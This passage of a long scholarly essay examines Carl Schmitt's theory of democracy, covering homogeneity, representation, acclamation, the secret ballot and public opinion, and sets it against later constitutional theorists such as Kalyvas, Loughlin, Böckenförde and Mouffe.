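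Schmitt also listed milder measures (pp. 262–263). The United States and Australia selected immigrants. Colonial powers governed foreign populations without making them citizens. Article 27 of Mexico's constitution provided for the nationalization of land and minerals. Other states withdrew citizenship from people they did not want. In Czechoslovakia, delegates of the Czech and Slovak parties drew up the constitution of 1920 without the non-Slavic population, which was mostly German or Hungarian.

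### What Schmitt described and what he endorsed

Most of this is description. In *Constitutional Theory* Schmitt openly called expulsion violent and did not recommend it. He was blunter in the 1926 preface, where he wrote that democracy requires homogeneity and, "if the need arises", the "elimination or eradication of heterogeneity" (p. 9). His examples were Turkey, which had expelled the Greeks, and Australia, which kept out immigrants who were not "the right type of settler".

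The English translation is milder than the German. Schmitt wrote "Ausscheidung oder Vernichtung des Heterogenen", and "Vernichtung" is the ordinary German word for annihilation. Two sentences later, the translation says a democracy shows its strength by knowing how to "refuse or keep at bay" what is foreign, where the German has "beseitigen", to get rid of. But "das Heterogene" can mean a foreign element as well as foreign persons, so assimilation would also count as getting rid of it, and neither of Schmitt's examples is a massacre.

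He endorsed the premise in both books. He held that every real democracy must be homogeneous, and he concluded that a state which consistently recognized human equality in public law would lose its substance (p. 263). The sentence about strength goes further by treating the removal of foreigners as an achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Schmitt celebrates the elimination of internal enemies as the essential activity of the popular sovereign. That is a fair reading of the preface but too strong for the 1928 chapter, where he reports the methods without praising them.

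Schmitt's account gives a democrat no democratic reason to prefer slow assimilation to deportation, and this omission matters more than his tone. He did write that it would be a great injustice not to respect the human worth of every individual (preface, p. 11), but he classed human equality as a liberal idea, not a democratic one.

The British Empire shows how much depends on the definition. Schmitt pointed out that over 300 million of its more than 400 million inhabitants were not British citizens, yet people still called Britain a democracy (preface, p. 10). He was answering Richard Thoma, a liberal jurist who identified democracy with universal and equal suffrage, and his charge of hypocrisy was a good one. But Thoma could have replied that the Empire was undemocratic to the extent that it excluded those people. Schmitt's example shows that democracies have excluded people, but it doesn't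 prove that they had to do so to be democracies.

### Rulers and ruled

Schmitt derived his definition of democracy as the "identity of ruler and ruled, governing and governed, commander and follower" (p. 264) from homogeneity. If all citizens share the same substance, none of them can claim power by being a better kind of person, as a nobleman or a priest might. Those who govern can have authority only because the others trust them and have given them the task. In Schmitt's phrase, they stand out "by the people, not from the people" (p. 266). Since rulers and ruled belong to the same people, the people rules itself.

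Schmitt thought Rousseau had already seen this, despite the title of *The Social Contract*. Rousseau begins with a free contract, but his general will exists only where citizens agree so completely that they can pass laws without discussion. Schmitt argued that people this united do not need a contract, and that a contract will not help people who are less united (preface, p. 14).

A democracy still involves command and obedience. Schmitt even thought that a democratic government could be harsher than a patriarchal king or a cautious oligarchy, because it could count on the people's confidence. He quoted with approval the Reichstag deputy Petersen, who had argued in a March 1920 debate on Article 48 that no form of state could secure the means of power with less objection than democracy. Schmitt added that limits on state power come from the liberal part of a constitution and are perhaps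 foreign to democracy (pp. 265–266).

Schmitt infers too much from the word "identity". A prisoner and his jailer may both be German and hate the same enemies without wanting the same thing. Sharing a nationality with the people in power means they are not foreigners, but it does not make their decisions mine. To close this gap, Schmitt relied on Rousseau's idea that a citizen who loses a vote was mistaken about his own true will (p. 260). Without that idea, sameness explains at most why a minority might put up with being outvoted.

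### Two principles of political form

In the preceding chapter, *Bourgeois Rechtsstaat and Political Form*, Schmitt asked how any people, democratic or not, becomes and remains a political unity. He thought this could happen through two principles. Under the principle of identity, a people is so alike, or so clearly bounded by nature, that it can act directly as it is. The principle of representation holds that the unity is never physically present, so particular persons must stand for it. He thought all forms of state mix the two (p. 239).

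Schmitt held that no state can exist without representation, even if all its citizens meet in one square. Only adults with a vote attend, and the political unity continues after they go home. Those present also have to act as citizens concerned with the whole, not as private persons defending their own interests. The principle of identity is strongest in a referendum, because voters settle the question themselves, but each must still vote as a "representative of the whole" (pp. 240–241). A people that tried to do without representation would end up with hardly any government. If it was also less united than it supposed, Schmitt expected it to sink into a merely cultural or economic existence in the service of a more political nation (p. 248).

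A state also needs identity, because representation takes place in public and there is no public without a people. A ruler who ignored the people would be left with what Schmitt called a state without people (pp. 241, 248).

The more a state relies on representation, the less alike its people need to be. Schmitt conceded that a strong enough representative could form a political unity out of different nations, confessions and classes (p. 248), and he thought that representation sometimes creates the unity in the first place. This weakens what he wrote in 1926, because complete homogeneity is necessary only for pure identity, which on his own account no state has ever achieved. Weimar had a parliament and a president, so it should have needed less homogeneity, but he never said how much less.

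Later jurists have not been much more exact. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, in *Homogenous People*, notes that the German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Maastricht Treaty referred only vaguely to a relative homogeneity of the people. She compares Schmitt's idea with those of Kelsen and of Hermann Heller, who understood homogeneity socially, and describes the role the multinational Habsburg Empire has played in such theories.

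### Representation, agency and interests

For Schmitt, to represent is "to make an invisible being visible and present through a publicly present one" (p. 243). The invisible being is the political unity of the people. He thought that nineteenth-century writers had ruined the concept by using it in the ordinary sense of acting for someone else, as a lawyer does for a client.

Representation, unlike an agent's work, is always public. A parliamentary committee that meets in secret may do useful work, but it represents nobody. Parliament itself no longer represents the people once people are convinced that the real decisions are made elsewhere and that the public debates are a formality (p. 242). A representative is also independent, whereas an agent takes instructions. An agent can look after anything, including a purely private interest, but only something with dignity can have a representative.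 In the eighteenth century, an ambassador represented the person of his king before another king, while a chargé d'affaires merely handled business. The French constitution of 1791 likewise treated the legislature and the king as representatives and the administrators as only agents (pp. 244, 246).

Because of this distinction, the governments of the German Confederation, founded in 1815, deliberately avoided the words "representative constitution" in Article 13 of their founding act and promised a constitution of estates. Delegates of the estates could defend the interests of nobles or towns without threatening the king, but an assembly that represented the whole people would have been his rival, because his position depended on being the people's only representative (p. 244).

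Schmitt used the concept of representation to explain how a government differs from a gang of pirates. A genuine government, he argued, represents the political unity of a people (p. 245). He rejected justice and usefulness as tests because even thieves can observe such norms among themselves. But pirates who seize a country can also hold ceremonies and speak in its name. Schmitt did not say how to recognize a genuine representative, and his remarks on parliament suggest that being one depends on whether people keep believing in it.

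### Kings, citizens and deputies

Absolute monarchy stands at one end of the scale. Schmitt reads "L'État c'est moi" to mean that the king alone represents the political unity of the nation (p. 239). Direct democracy stands at the other end. There the citizens decide for themselves and, in the ideal case, hardly need to discuss anything because they all want the same thing. Schmitt thought this was, strictly speaking, the only kind of democracy, and that the representative element of a "representative democracy" is undemocratic (p. 251).

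Parliament lies in between, and Schmitt classed it as aristocratic. The liberal deputy was supposed to be an educated man who thought only of the whole, and an assembly of such men was an elite that represented the nation. In the nineteenth century parliament represented the nation against the king. Once the king had lost his power, it would have had to represent the nation against its own voters, and it could not sustain that role. Its character depended on whether voters were choosing the best people to stand above them or hiring agents to look after their interests. Schmitt thought that, with permanent party organizations in control, the deputies had become agents and parliament a committee of the voters (pp. 250–251).

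This is a shrewd account of what mass parties did to parliaments, but it sets a very high standard for representation. Deputies who answer to a party may still have to defend their votes in public and settle questions for the whole country, and a liberal could consider that enough.

### The elected president

The Weimar presidency seemed to satisfy the principles of both identity and representation. Schmitt described a republic's president as the "republican version of the monarch" in a parliamentary monarchy (p. 316). The President had taken over much of the Kaiser's authority, commanded the armed forces and could dissolve the Reichstag. He was a single, visible, independent person who stood for the whole state, as representation requires. In France, parliament chose the president, because politicians remembered that Louis Napoleon, elected by the people, had overthrown the republic in 1851.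 The Weimar Assembly instead let the people choose, under Article 41. His authority therefore came from the confidence of the ruled, as identity requires, and he could appeal to them directly against the Reichstag by dissolving it or calling a referendum.

If the whole people really placed its trust in one man above the parties, Schmitt wrote, the presidential election would be "a marvelous acclamation of the German people" (p. 370). Such a president would have to be a political leader, while the Chancellor depended on a shifting coalition in the Reichstag. Schmitt saw the danger of having two leaders but did not want voters to settle every quarrel between them, since people elect leaders to lead. He also recognized that party coalitions might pick the candidate, in which case they would choose a loyal follower or someone harmless (p. 371).

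By the end of 1927 the Germans had elected a president only once, since Ebert had never stood in a popular election. Schmitt thought that Hindenburg had the confidence of most Germans across party lines, but he attributed this to the war, not to the constitution. In April 1925 Hindenburg had won with 48.3 per cent of the vote, against 45.3 per cent for the Centre politician Wilhelm Marx and 6.4 per cent for the Communist Ernst Thälmann. Legally, this made him the choice of the entire people, including those who had not voted (p. 268).

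## Acclamation and public opinion: how a people decides

Counting Hindenburg as everyone's choice was a legal fiction. Schmitt thought every election and referendum depended on such a fiction, because a constitution can organize voting but can never fully organize the people (pp. 271, 279). Acclamation, in which an assembled crowd declares its consent or disapproval, needs no voting procedure (p. 131).

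### What a crowd can decide

In Schmitt's description, the people call out, cheer a leader or a proposal, honour a king, or refuse their approval by complaining or keeping silent (p. 272). They cannot draft a clause or choose among six versions of it. Schmitt saw no great disadvantage in this because he thought a people's yes or no becomes simpler the more the question concerns its whole existence. He admitted, though, that in a crisis the no is clearer than the yes (pp. 131–132).

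In Berlin on 9 November 1918, for example, the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann proclaimed a German republic from the Reichstag, and a couple of hours later the revolutionary Karl Liebknecht proclaimed a socialist one at the royal palace. Crowds cheered both men. These events fit well with Schmitt's account that the people clearly rejected the monarchy. But acclamation settled at most two of the five fundamental decisions he found in the Weimar Constitution, those for a republic and perhaps for democracy.

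Schmitt defined the acclaiming people negatively, as those who hold no office and do not govern. He quoted Schopenhauer's remark that whoever knows no Latin belongs to the people. In 1789 the French middle class could call itself the people because it stood opposite the nobility, but once it had property and power, the term came to mean the workers (pp. 271–272). If a party opened an office to file popular initiatives all year round, Schmitt would have called those initiatives party petitions, whatever the constitution called them.

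Schmitt took his reason for requiring an assembly from Rousseau, who denied that anyone can represent the sovereign people. He explained that a representative stands in for something absent, whereas an assembled people is already present (p. 272). His examples of such a people were the Athenian assembly, the Roman Forum, an army and the open-air meetings of Swiss cantons. He also considered a crowd at a festival or in a stadium a potential political force, provided it had not come as an organized interest group. The Weimar Constitution protected freedom of assembly but gave the assembled crowd no public function, and Schmitt thought liberal constitutions typically ignored the sovereign in this way (p. 273).

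This argument is hard to reconcile with his view that even all the citizens gathered in one square are not the political unity itself (p. 240). The Berlin crowds were a small part of Germany's citizens, and nobody in Munich or Königsberg had sent them. If they still spoke for the Germans, they were representing people who were absent.

### Peterson and the lecture of 1926

Schmitt owed much of his idea of acclamation to his friend Erik Peterson, a Protestant theologian who came to the University of Bonn in 1924 and later became a Catholic. Peterson had noticed how many legal terms the New Testament contains, according to Church Life Journal's *Political Theology's Haunting of Contemporary Politics*. In *Heis Theos* (1926) he studied the ancient acclamation "One God". Sferrazza Papa's *Acclaiming* (2021) explains that Peterson thought acclamations had legal force in antiquity, so that a crowd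 that hailed an emperor helped to make him the ruler. Herrero's *Carl Schmitt on the Transformations of the People in Modernity* (2023) mentions Roman public law and German conservative thought as other possible sources.

The historian Ernst Kantorowicz later studied a medieval litany, "Christ conquers, Christ reigns, Christ commands", which the Church sang in honour of kings. In his view, the chants confirmed and strengthened a ruler's power without conferring it. Schmitt's theory needs Peterson's account, because if a crowd only confirms a power that already exists, the constitution rests on that power, not on the crowd. Evidence about late Roman emperors cannot settle which account fits a modern founding.

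Sferrazza Papa retells an older case from Plutarch. Candidates for the Spartan council of elders walked silently through the assembly one at a time, in an order decided by lot. Judges shut in a nearby room recorded how loud the shouting was each time, without knowing which candidate had caused it. Aristotle called the method childish, but it did guard against biased judges. Schmitt's acclamation has no such judges, so the person who wants a crowd's approval can also be the one who announces it.

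Schmitt first set out his view of acclamation in a lecture to the Berlin Law Society on 11 December 1926, which he expanded into a short book, *Volksentscheid und Volksbegehren* ("Referendum and Popular Initiative", 1927). There he called acclamation the "Urphänomen" (original phenomenon) of democracy. He wrote that the people can be "any multitude that irrevocably appears as such" (Herrero's translation). By this standard, a crowd becomes the people by succeeding, so one can only tell afterwards which crowd was the people.

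Most of the book concerns the rules on popular legislation in Article 73, under which only the President could call a referendum on the budget, taxes or official salaries. Schmitt argued against the jurist Heinrich Triepel that voters could not propose financial laws of any kind. Vinx concludes in *Carl Schmitt on the Limits of Direct Democracy* that Schmitt wanted to restrict popular initiatives as far as possible and should not be seen as a champion of direct democracy. The initiative was only a constituted power, so restricting it did not contradict the people's right to make a new constitution. But Vinx's finding suggests that Schmitt trusted voters with little once they had a constitution.

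### The secret ballot

Schmitt's best-known criticism of modern elections is that the secret ballot "is not democratic" (p. 273). He regarded voting as a public function, which citizens exercise as members of the state. In the booth, he argued, each citizen is isolated at the decisive moment and becomes a private man, expressing an opinion shaped by his religion or his economic interests. Officials then add up the ballots, but Schmitt thought the people had not acted as a people at any point in the process.

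Schmitt noted that the law requires a civil servant to keep official secrets but lets a voter tell anyone how he voted. He inferred that ballot secrecy protects a private person's freedom and does not belong to a public office (p. 274). Critics on the left have made similar complaints, including Jean-Paul Sartre, who called elections a trap for fools.

Schmitt conceded that secret voting had been "relatively justified" as a defence against governments that put pressure on voters. This concession deserves more weight than he gave it. In elections to the Prussian lower house, men had to declare their votes aloud until 1918, so a landlord or employer could find out how his tenants or workers had voted. Acclamation exposes a dissenter to everyone standing nearby. If the crowd is ready to beat him up, we can infer little about his will from whether he cheers or stays silent.

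Schmitt also attributed the secret ballot to liberal individualism, with Jeremy Bentham as his typical liberal. But John Stuart Mill, also a liberal, opposed it in 1861 for much the same reason as Schmitt. He thought a vote was a public trust for which the voter should answer. The Chartists, a British working-class movement that wanted the vote for every man, had demanded the secret ballot in 1838. The secret ballot seems to have appealed most to people who had reason to fear voting openly.

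### A device in every home

Schmitt noted that the Americans were using voting machines with registers and buttons to keep the ballot secret. He imagined that one day everyone might express political opinions continuously, without leaving home, through an apparatus connected to a central office that only had to read off the results (p. 274). In his view, this would prove that the state and the public had become entirely private, and would not be "an especially intensive democracy".

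He explained this with Rousseau's distinction between the general will, which aims at the common good, and the will of all, which is the sum of what individuals want for themselves. In Schmitt's view, the office would only ever collect the will of all. Even an opinion shared by millions of private people would not be public opinion, because they would not have formed or expressed it together.

Rousseau only partly supports Schmitt on this point. For Rousseau, a will is general because of what people want, not where they are when they express it. Someone alone at home can consider what would be best for the country, while a crowd in a square can demand what serves its members' private interests. Rousseau also thought that well-informed citizens would be most likely to arrive at the general will if they did not communicate with each other before voting, since no faction could then form. Schmitt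 himself required voters in a referendum to act as representatives of the whole, which they can do without being gathered in one place.

A better argument for Schmitt would be that people in a crowd learn what the others want. Each person hears the others and knows that they hear him, so they can act together as scattered individuals cannot. In Schmitt's example, opinions go only to the central office. If the office published the results at once, people at home would learn much the same thing as people in the crowd, and the objection would be much weaker.

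Schmitt seems to have moved in this direction in old age. In a 1970 newspaper article on "TV democracy", quoted by Herrero, he wrote that representation in the old sense no longer existed, because modern technology seemed to make possible a permanent and transparent identity of social and political groups. Herrero takes this as a sign that he was imagining direct democracy without representatives. The article's subtitle, "The Aggressiveness of Progress", suggests he had mixed feelings about it.

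### Public opinion as acclamation

More than sixty million Germans could not meet in a square, so Schmitt turned to public opinion, which he called "the modern type of acclamation" (p. 275). Like a crowd's shout, public opinion is unorganized and approves or disapproves of those who govern. In his view, making it an official body by law would destroy it. He described this form of acclamation as "diffuse" and admitted that neither sociologists nor jurists had solved the problem it posed.

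This changes his theory more than he acknowledged. Three pages earlier he had written that only the "truly assembled people are the people", yet most newspaper readers never assemble. If they can form a public opinion, physical presence is not essential. Schmitt could reasonably answer that readers discuss the news openly and know that others are doing the same, while a voter in the booth is isolated. But this answer only requires people to express their views in public, which they can do without gathering in one place.

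In this account, elections were still useful as indicators of public opinion. Schmitt admired the English practice of treating by-elections as a verdict on the government, and regretted that the German list system had abolished them (pp. 278–279). He thought a genuine democracy follows such indicators faithfully, though the secret ballot, candidate lists and the wording of questions make them less reliable.

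Schmitt's example of a bad indicator was the referendum of June 1926 on taking the property of the former royal families without compensation. About 14.5 million people voted in favour and fewer than 600,000 against. But Article 75 required more than half the electorate to vote, so opponents did best by staying at home, and the proposal failed. Schmitt remarked that the people who expressed no will, and perhaps had none, had decided the matter (p. 270).

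Schmitt thought public opinion rarely becomes so unanimous that nobody can mistake it. He gave the example of 1920, when the Allies demanded that Germany hand over nearly 900 alleged war criminals and Germans protested (p. 278). The Allies let a German court try some of the accused instead. A nationalist and a Social Democrat could both reject a foreign demand, but that is little evidence that they could have agreed on a constitution.

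### Who makes public opinion

Schmitt wrote that parties and groups influence public opinion and even make it (p. 275). Democracies have always had demagogues, from the popular leaders of Athens to the party bosses of American cities. To these he added the press, film and other "psycho-technical" methods of handling great masses of people. He thought legal rules could not bring all this under control, and that there was always a danger that "invisible and irresponsible social powers" would direct public opinion and the will of the people.

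He then answered that the danger is not great as long as the people are substantively alike and have the political consciousness to distinguish friend from enemy. If they lose these qualities, no organization or statute will help. Turning the parties into official bodies, for example, would achieve nothing, because new parties would form outside them.

This answer has some merit. A newspaper campaign may change what people think of a tariff, but it would hardly have persuaded the Poles of Posen in 1919 that they were Germans. Schmitt could also point out that someone has always influenced opinion, so demanding a democracy free of influence is unreasonable.

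By Schmitt's own account, however, Germany did not clearly meet the condition. He asked whether public opinion could survive as a unified force once class competed with the idea of the people and endangered homogeneity (p. 277). He also described proportional representation, which Germany used to elect the Reichstag, as a threat to homogeneity (p. 269). If he was right about both, hidden powers were a serious danger in the state he was writing about, though he never drew that conclusion.

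The safeguard also depends on the media it is supposed to guard against. People learn much of what they know about their history and their enemies from newspapers and films, so whoever controls these can influence their sense of friend and enemy. A people deceived about its enemies will feel as sure of them as one that has judged correctly.

Homogeneity may even make people easier to deceive. Schmitt expected citizens to trust rulers who were like themselves. In 1927 Alfred Hugenberg, who already owned newspapers and a news agency, took over Ufa, Germany's largest film company. The following year he became leader of the German National People's Party. Few of his readers would have seen him, a German nationalist, as an alien power, so watching for foreign enemies did not protect them from him.

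By 1933 Schmitt was treating control of opinion as an ordinary instrument of government. Herrero quotes an essay from that year in which Schmitt ranked the techniques for forming public opinion and the general will alongside weapons as sources of state power, and added that every modern state had to control broadcasting extensively. Such control is no longer invisible, but public approval is poor evidence of a government's legitimacy when the government has produced that approval.

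### When unanimity is worthless

Schmitt had his own standard for rejecting apparent consent. Kelsen had argued that it is more just for ninety people to rule over ten than for ten to rule over ninety. Schmitt appealed to Rousseau and objected that counting heads misses what democracy is about. In his view, it is not democracy if ninety corrupt people rule over ten honourable ones. A hundred slavish people produce no free will, and a thousand politically indifferent people produce no political will, even if they all agree (p. 280).

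These examples rule out more than Schmitt seems to have noticed. Elsewhere in the book he counts silence in quiet times as continuing consent to the constitution (p. 132), though much of that silence must come from indifferent people. In discussing Napoleon's plebiscites, he also says that most citizens prefer to leave political decisions to others and readily approve what has already happened (p. 134). Anyone who applies the standard has to find out why people agreed, and can't learn that from how loudly they cheered.

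### Answering and asking

In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), Schmitt wrote that the people "cannot advise, deliberate, or discuss." In his view, they cannot write laws, though they can approve a draft put before them. Above all, they cannot ask a question, only answer yes or no to one that someone else has asked (p. 90).

Schmitt had already made part of this point in his 1927 work, where he connected it with the secret ballot. Officials counting millions of slips need a single, exactly worded question, since otherwise anyone could read almost anything into the result. In 1928 he wrote that the value of the answer depends entirely on how the question is posed (p. 269). By 1932 he described the limit as a fact about the people, not just about a method of counting.

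The Weimar Constitution allowed one-tenth of the voters to propose a law, so some citizens could put a question to the people. Schmitt replied that these petitioners were a minority and not the people (p. 270). The real power then lies with whoever chooses the question's wording and timing. Schmitt recognized this, and in 1932 he wanted a government with enough authority that people would trust it to ask the question. In his account, people could correct a government that asked the wrong question only by answering no.

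Sferrazza Papa, following the Italian jurist Gaetano Azzariti, objects that acclamation is always a response to someone else, usually a leader. On this view, Schmitt meant to celebrate the people's power to decide but left them able only to applaud. The objection is too strong, because a people can reject something without being asked. In November 1918 the Germans rejected the Kaiser, though nobody in authority had asked them whether they wanted to keep him. But founding a new order also requires the people to accept a constitution, which they can do only after someone has proposed one.

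### Acclamation in mass and social media

Jürgen Habermas made the same connection between acclamation and public opinion in 1962, but he saw it as a sign of decay. He thought public opinion should come from citizens who argue with and enlighten each other. Instead, advertisers and political publicists appealed to unconscious inclinations and produced a population ready to acclaim. Those who won its approval took on no obligation in return. Schmitt had asked whether hidden powers would direct public opinion, but Habermas considered the absence of argument a defect even if everyone could see who was directing opinion.

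In *The Kingdom and the Glory*, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben returned to Peterson and Kantorowicz. He argued that acclamation helps constitute political power, and that the media now spread acclamation, which once belonged to liturgy and court ceremony, throughout society. Sferrazza Papa regrets that Agamben did not study how this works in practice.

The political theorist Mitchell Dean took up that task in *Three Forms of Democratic Political Acclamation* (2017), which distinguishes the chants and gestures of an assembled crowd, the public opinion that forms through mass media, and the following, liking and unfriending that people do on social media. He finds all three in today's liberal democracies. In *Political acclamation, social media and the public mood*, also from 2017, he calls the result of countless posts a "public mood". *Populism, Governmentality, and Acclamatory Democracy*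 (2026) applies the theme of acclamation to populism, which it treats as a critique of liberal government and its intermediaries in the name of the sovereign people.

Dean connects social media with Schmitt's home device, and both let people register their opinions from home at any hour. But other users can see and respond to a like or an angry comment, whereas the opinions in Schmitt's example went only to an office. Social media therefore have some of the publicity that Schmitt found lacking in the voting booth, though without the physical presence.

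Social media platforms also have owners who decide what people see. *Twitter as political acclamation* (2023) used regression models to measure acclamation in the communication of three American presidents. It was an essential feature for all three but took different forms, partly because Twitter's algorithms affected each president differently. Such figures therefore reflect the effects of the software as well as the people's applause. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Facebook and Twitter blocked Donald Trump's accounts. Sferrazza Papa sees private companies' power to admit or exclude any speaker as something new in the control of public opinion.

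## Democratic and constitutional defences of the theory

Many readers who rejected Schmitt's politics have still found *Constitutional Theory* useful. Göztepe retells a story about Pinchas Rosen, a German-born lawyer who became Israel's first justice minister in 1948. While drafting a constitution, Rosen urgently requested the book from the Hebrew University. Its library stood on Mount Scopus, where civilians could not go alone, so soldiers under United Nations protection had to fetch the book. Nobody knows whether Rosen wanted to borrow from Schmitt or to understand why Weimar had collapsed.

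Andreas Kalyvas, Joel Colón-Ríos, Martin Loughlin, Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde and Chantal Mouffe each keep a different part of the theory, but they all hold that procedures cannot explain their own authority. Article 76 set out how the Reichstag could amend the Weimar Constitution, but a vote under Article 76 could not show why anyone should follow that article. Voters also cannot settle by voting who was entitled to vote, and no statute can make the losers accept the result. Kelsen accepted this and presupposed the first norm. The five want a fuller explanation, though not necessarily Schmitt's.

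### Founding as a joint act

Kalyvas, a political theorist at the New School for Social Research, thinks Schmitt located popular sovereignty correctly. Kalyvas's *Constituent Power* (2013) distinguishes the power to command from the power to found. A king commands his subjects, while a sovereign people sets up institutions and is therefore a lawgiver rather than a ruler.

Kalyvas bases his test of legitimacy on the prefix "con-" in "constitute", a word he reads as "establish together". He argues that nobody can do this alone, and that people who do it together act as equals. A constitution is therefore democratically legitimate to the extent that people took part in making it freely, equally and without exclusions. If a group takes over constitution-making and shuts out those who will live under the result, Kalyvas calls it usurpation, even if the new order works.

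He therefore has no use for Schmitt's idea of homogeneity. In his view, a people acquires its public identity by founding something and is not a natural unity. He also has to give up Schmitt's broad idea of tacit consent, because people who only keep quiet have not helped to make anything.

In *Democracy and the Politics of the Extraordinary* (2008), Kalyvas explains that between rare foundings, parties, officials and interest groups conduct ordinary politics under the law, and most citizens are passive. Citizens occasionally interrupt this without overthrowing the constitution, for example through civil disobedience, an idea he takes from Hannah Arendt.

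This picture helps Kalyvas answer the liberal theorist Stephen Holmes, who called it meaningless to speak of popular government without a legal framework that lets the electorate form a coherent will. In the chapter *Toward a Theory of Democratic Constitutionalism*, Kalyvas replies that Schmitt distinguished the people who make a constitution from the people who vote under it. Holmes is right about voters, but someone had to create the framework they use. In another chapter, *The Extra-Institutional Sovereign*, Kalyvas notes that the liberal constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman also separates normal from higher lawmaking, so accepting the distinction does not commit anyone to Schmitt's authoritarianism.

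In his *Book Review* (2011), John Wolfe Ackerman objects that Kalyvas portrays ordinary politics as so lifeless that he then needs civil disobedience to revive it. Ackerman reads Arendt as thinking that people begin new things in the course of everyday life.

The more damaging objection came from Jean Cohen's *Beyond Political Theology* (2000), a comment on an earlier version of Kalyvas's argument. Cohen asks who decides which people belong to the group that founds the constitution. She argues that without institutions and specified procedures, popular participation in a founding will be democratic only in the sense that a plebiscite is. Kalyvas can answer that his test rules out foundings that exclude people. But applying the test means finding out who took part and on what terms, and that requires the kind of rules Schmitt thought constituent power could do without.

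Kalyvas tries to avoid this by treating equality as part of the concept. In all theories of constituent power, he writes, people found new orders jointly and voluntarily. That is not true of Schmitt's theory, which allowed a king or a few leading families to hold constituent power. Kalyvas also quotes with approval the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who required only that "some of those who are being governed" take part. A very unequal founding could meet that condition.

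### A standing way to remake the constitution

Colón-Ríos, a constitutional lawyer at Victoria University of Wellington, is less interested in how a constitution began than in who can change it. In the United States, Canada and Britain, legislatures usually control constitutional change, so the people who hold power also decide its terms. He argues in *The Legitimacy of the Juridical* that a constitution has democratic legitimacy only if citizens have a way to remake it, a position he calls weak constitutionalism.

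He keeps Schmitt's distinction between amending a constitution and making one, but drops the view that no rule can prescribe how a people makes one. *A Reply to Professor Zoran Oklopcic* gives the example of a constituent assembly that voters convene by referendum and whose proposals take effect only if the people ratify them. Schmitt thought a people could only answer yes or no to someone else's question. In this example, citizens would also decide whether to reopen the constitution, though the assembly would still write the draft.

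If the constitution lays down this route, Schmitt would have called it a constituted power, like the referendum under Article 73. Colón-Ríos can accept the label, because he cares that citizens can bypass the legislature. But a president, rather than the citizens, might control the process. *Towards an Institutionalist Vision of Constituent Power* warns that would-be autocrats often appeal to the people's authority over the constitution to get round inconvenient amendment rules, and use plebiscites as cover. Two referendums are a weak safeguard if the same leader chooses the date, the electoral rules and the question.

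A related worry is that a majority might use the process to abolish rights. Colón-Ríos replies that governments are much more likely than the people to do so, and notes that participatory processes in Ecuador, Bolivia and Venezuela produced constitutions with extensive rights. He counts officials' violations of those rights as further evidence against governments. This understates the constitution-makers' responsibility, because they also decided how much power the government would have.

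Vergara (2021), in *On the Limits of Elitist Theories of Constituent Power*, criticizes him from a more radical position. She argues that his later book, *Constituent Power and the Law* (2020), relies on an elitist theory of democracy and presupposes a unitary nation-state. The second charge is serious for a country like Bolivia, whose 2009 constitution recognizes many indigenous nations, because a referendum of "the people" there already treats them as one body of voters.

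### A relation between people and state

Loughlin (2017), in *On Constituent Power*, explains why so much legal theory leaves the concept out. Public lawyers, he says, study how a constitution distributes power among institutions and how officials use it, but they should also ask how political power comes about. Legal positivists cannot ask this, because their method can only establish whether a norm is valid within an existing order. They therefore see constituent power as either a myth or brute force. Loughlin calls this "constitutional thought in blinkers", because courts and statutes work only under political conditions that they did not create.

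So far Loughlin is close to Schmitt, but he does not think that constituent power is anybody's will. A crowd of individuals becomes a people only when its members picture themselves as a unity, so "the people" is already a representation. That picture has power only through institutions, which divide the same people into rulers and ruled. Loughlin therefore locates political power in the relation between how people imagine their constitution and how they are actually governed.

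Loughlin rejects as "mysterious" Schmitt's idea that a people is already alike before it makes a constitution. He also rejects the idea of a people with one will, which he thinks leads to totalitarianism because anyone who opposes such a people must be its enemy. He keeps Schmitt's observation that the people are also those who hold no office and can always trouble those who do. Parliaments, presidents and constitutional courts have each claimed to be the people's true voice. For Loughlin, the point of constituent power is that none of them can settle who represents the people.

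David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, thinks lawyers do not need the concept. He argues that law's authority comes from its own qualities, such as the principles officials must respect when they exercise power, rather than from a people's past decision. Loughlin replies that this ignores how constitutional authority came to exist. The reply is good history but does less to justify obedience, since a state that began in conquest might still earn its citizens' obedience by treating them lawfully for a century.

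Loughlin's theory is also hard to use. If constituent power never belongs to any institution, citizens can use his theory to expose a president who claims to embody the people, but not to judge whether a particular assembly had the right to give them a constitution, which was the question Schmitt wanted to answer.

### Cohesion that a liberal state cannot guarantee

Böckenförde (1930–2019) knew Schmitt personally and learned a great deal from him, but he was a Social Democrat and served as a judge on West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. He is best known for writing, in a 1960s essay on secularization, that the liberal, secular state lives on preconditions it cannot itself guarantee. Such a state relies on citizens to restrain themselves and feel some solidarity with each other. If it tried to compel these attitudes, it would no longer be liberal.

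This concern comes from Böckenförde's reading of Schmitt. In an essay in *Law as Politics*, edited by Dyzenhaus (1998), he denies that Schmitt wanted citizens to treat each other as enemies. On his reading, the state exists to keep domestic quarrels from turning into enmity. Any quarrel can escalate, whether it concerns universities or, as he suggests, rubbish disposal. Bismarck's campaign against the Catholic Church in the 1870s, the Kulturkampf, came close to an existential conflict before Bismarck sought a reconciliation.

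The state can keep the peace in this way only if its people are already relatively homogeneous. In the essay Böckenförde treats this homogeneity as existing before the constitution, not as produced by it. He is explaining Schmitt's view there, and he ends by asking whether Schmitt was right about the political and whether Schmitt gave liberty its proper importance. Böckenförde's own famous sentence allows for liberty, because under it a liberal state may not secure cohesion by force. That rules out expulsions like those of 1923, to which Schmitt had raised no democratic objection.

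West Germany is a difficult case for the view that a constitution can succeed only if cohesion already exists. In American surveys from the late 1940s, about half of Germans thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. Attachment to the new constitution, the Basic Law, grew after 1949 as people lived under it and became more prosperous. The state could not have guaranteed this, so Böckenförde's claim still holds. But schools, courts and social insurance can help create the cohesion a state needs, so a constitution may succeed without much of it at the start. Böckenförde's "relative" homogeneity is also as vague as Schmitt's, so it is hard to tell when a country has too little.

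### Who belongs to "we"

In "Carl Schmitt and the Paradox of Liberal Democracy", also in *Law as Politics*, the left-wing Belgian political theorist Mouffe agrees with Schmitt that democracy requires a boundary between citizens and everyone else, though she does not want to make citizens more alike. Liberals who speak of universal human rights still assume that someone has decided who votes in France and who may settle there. Mouffe thinks that when they present such arrangements as neutral or merely reasonable, they hide a political choice from people who might want to contest it.

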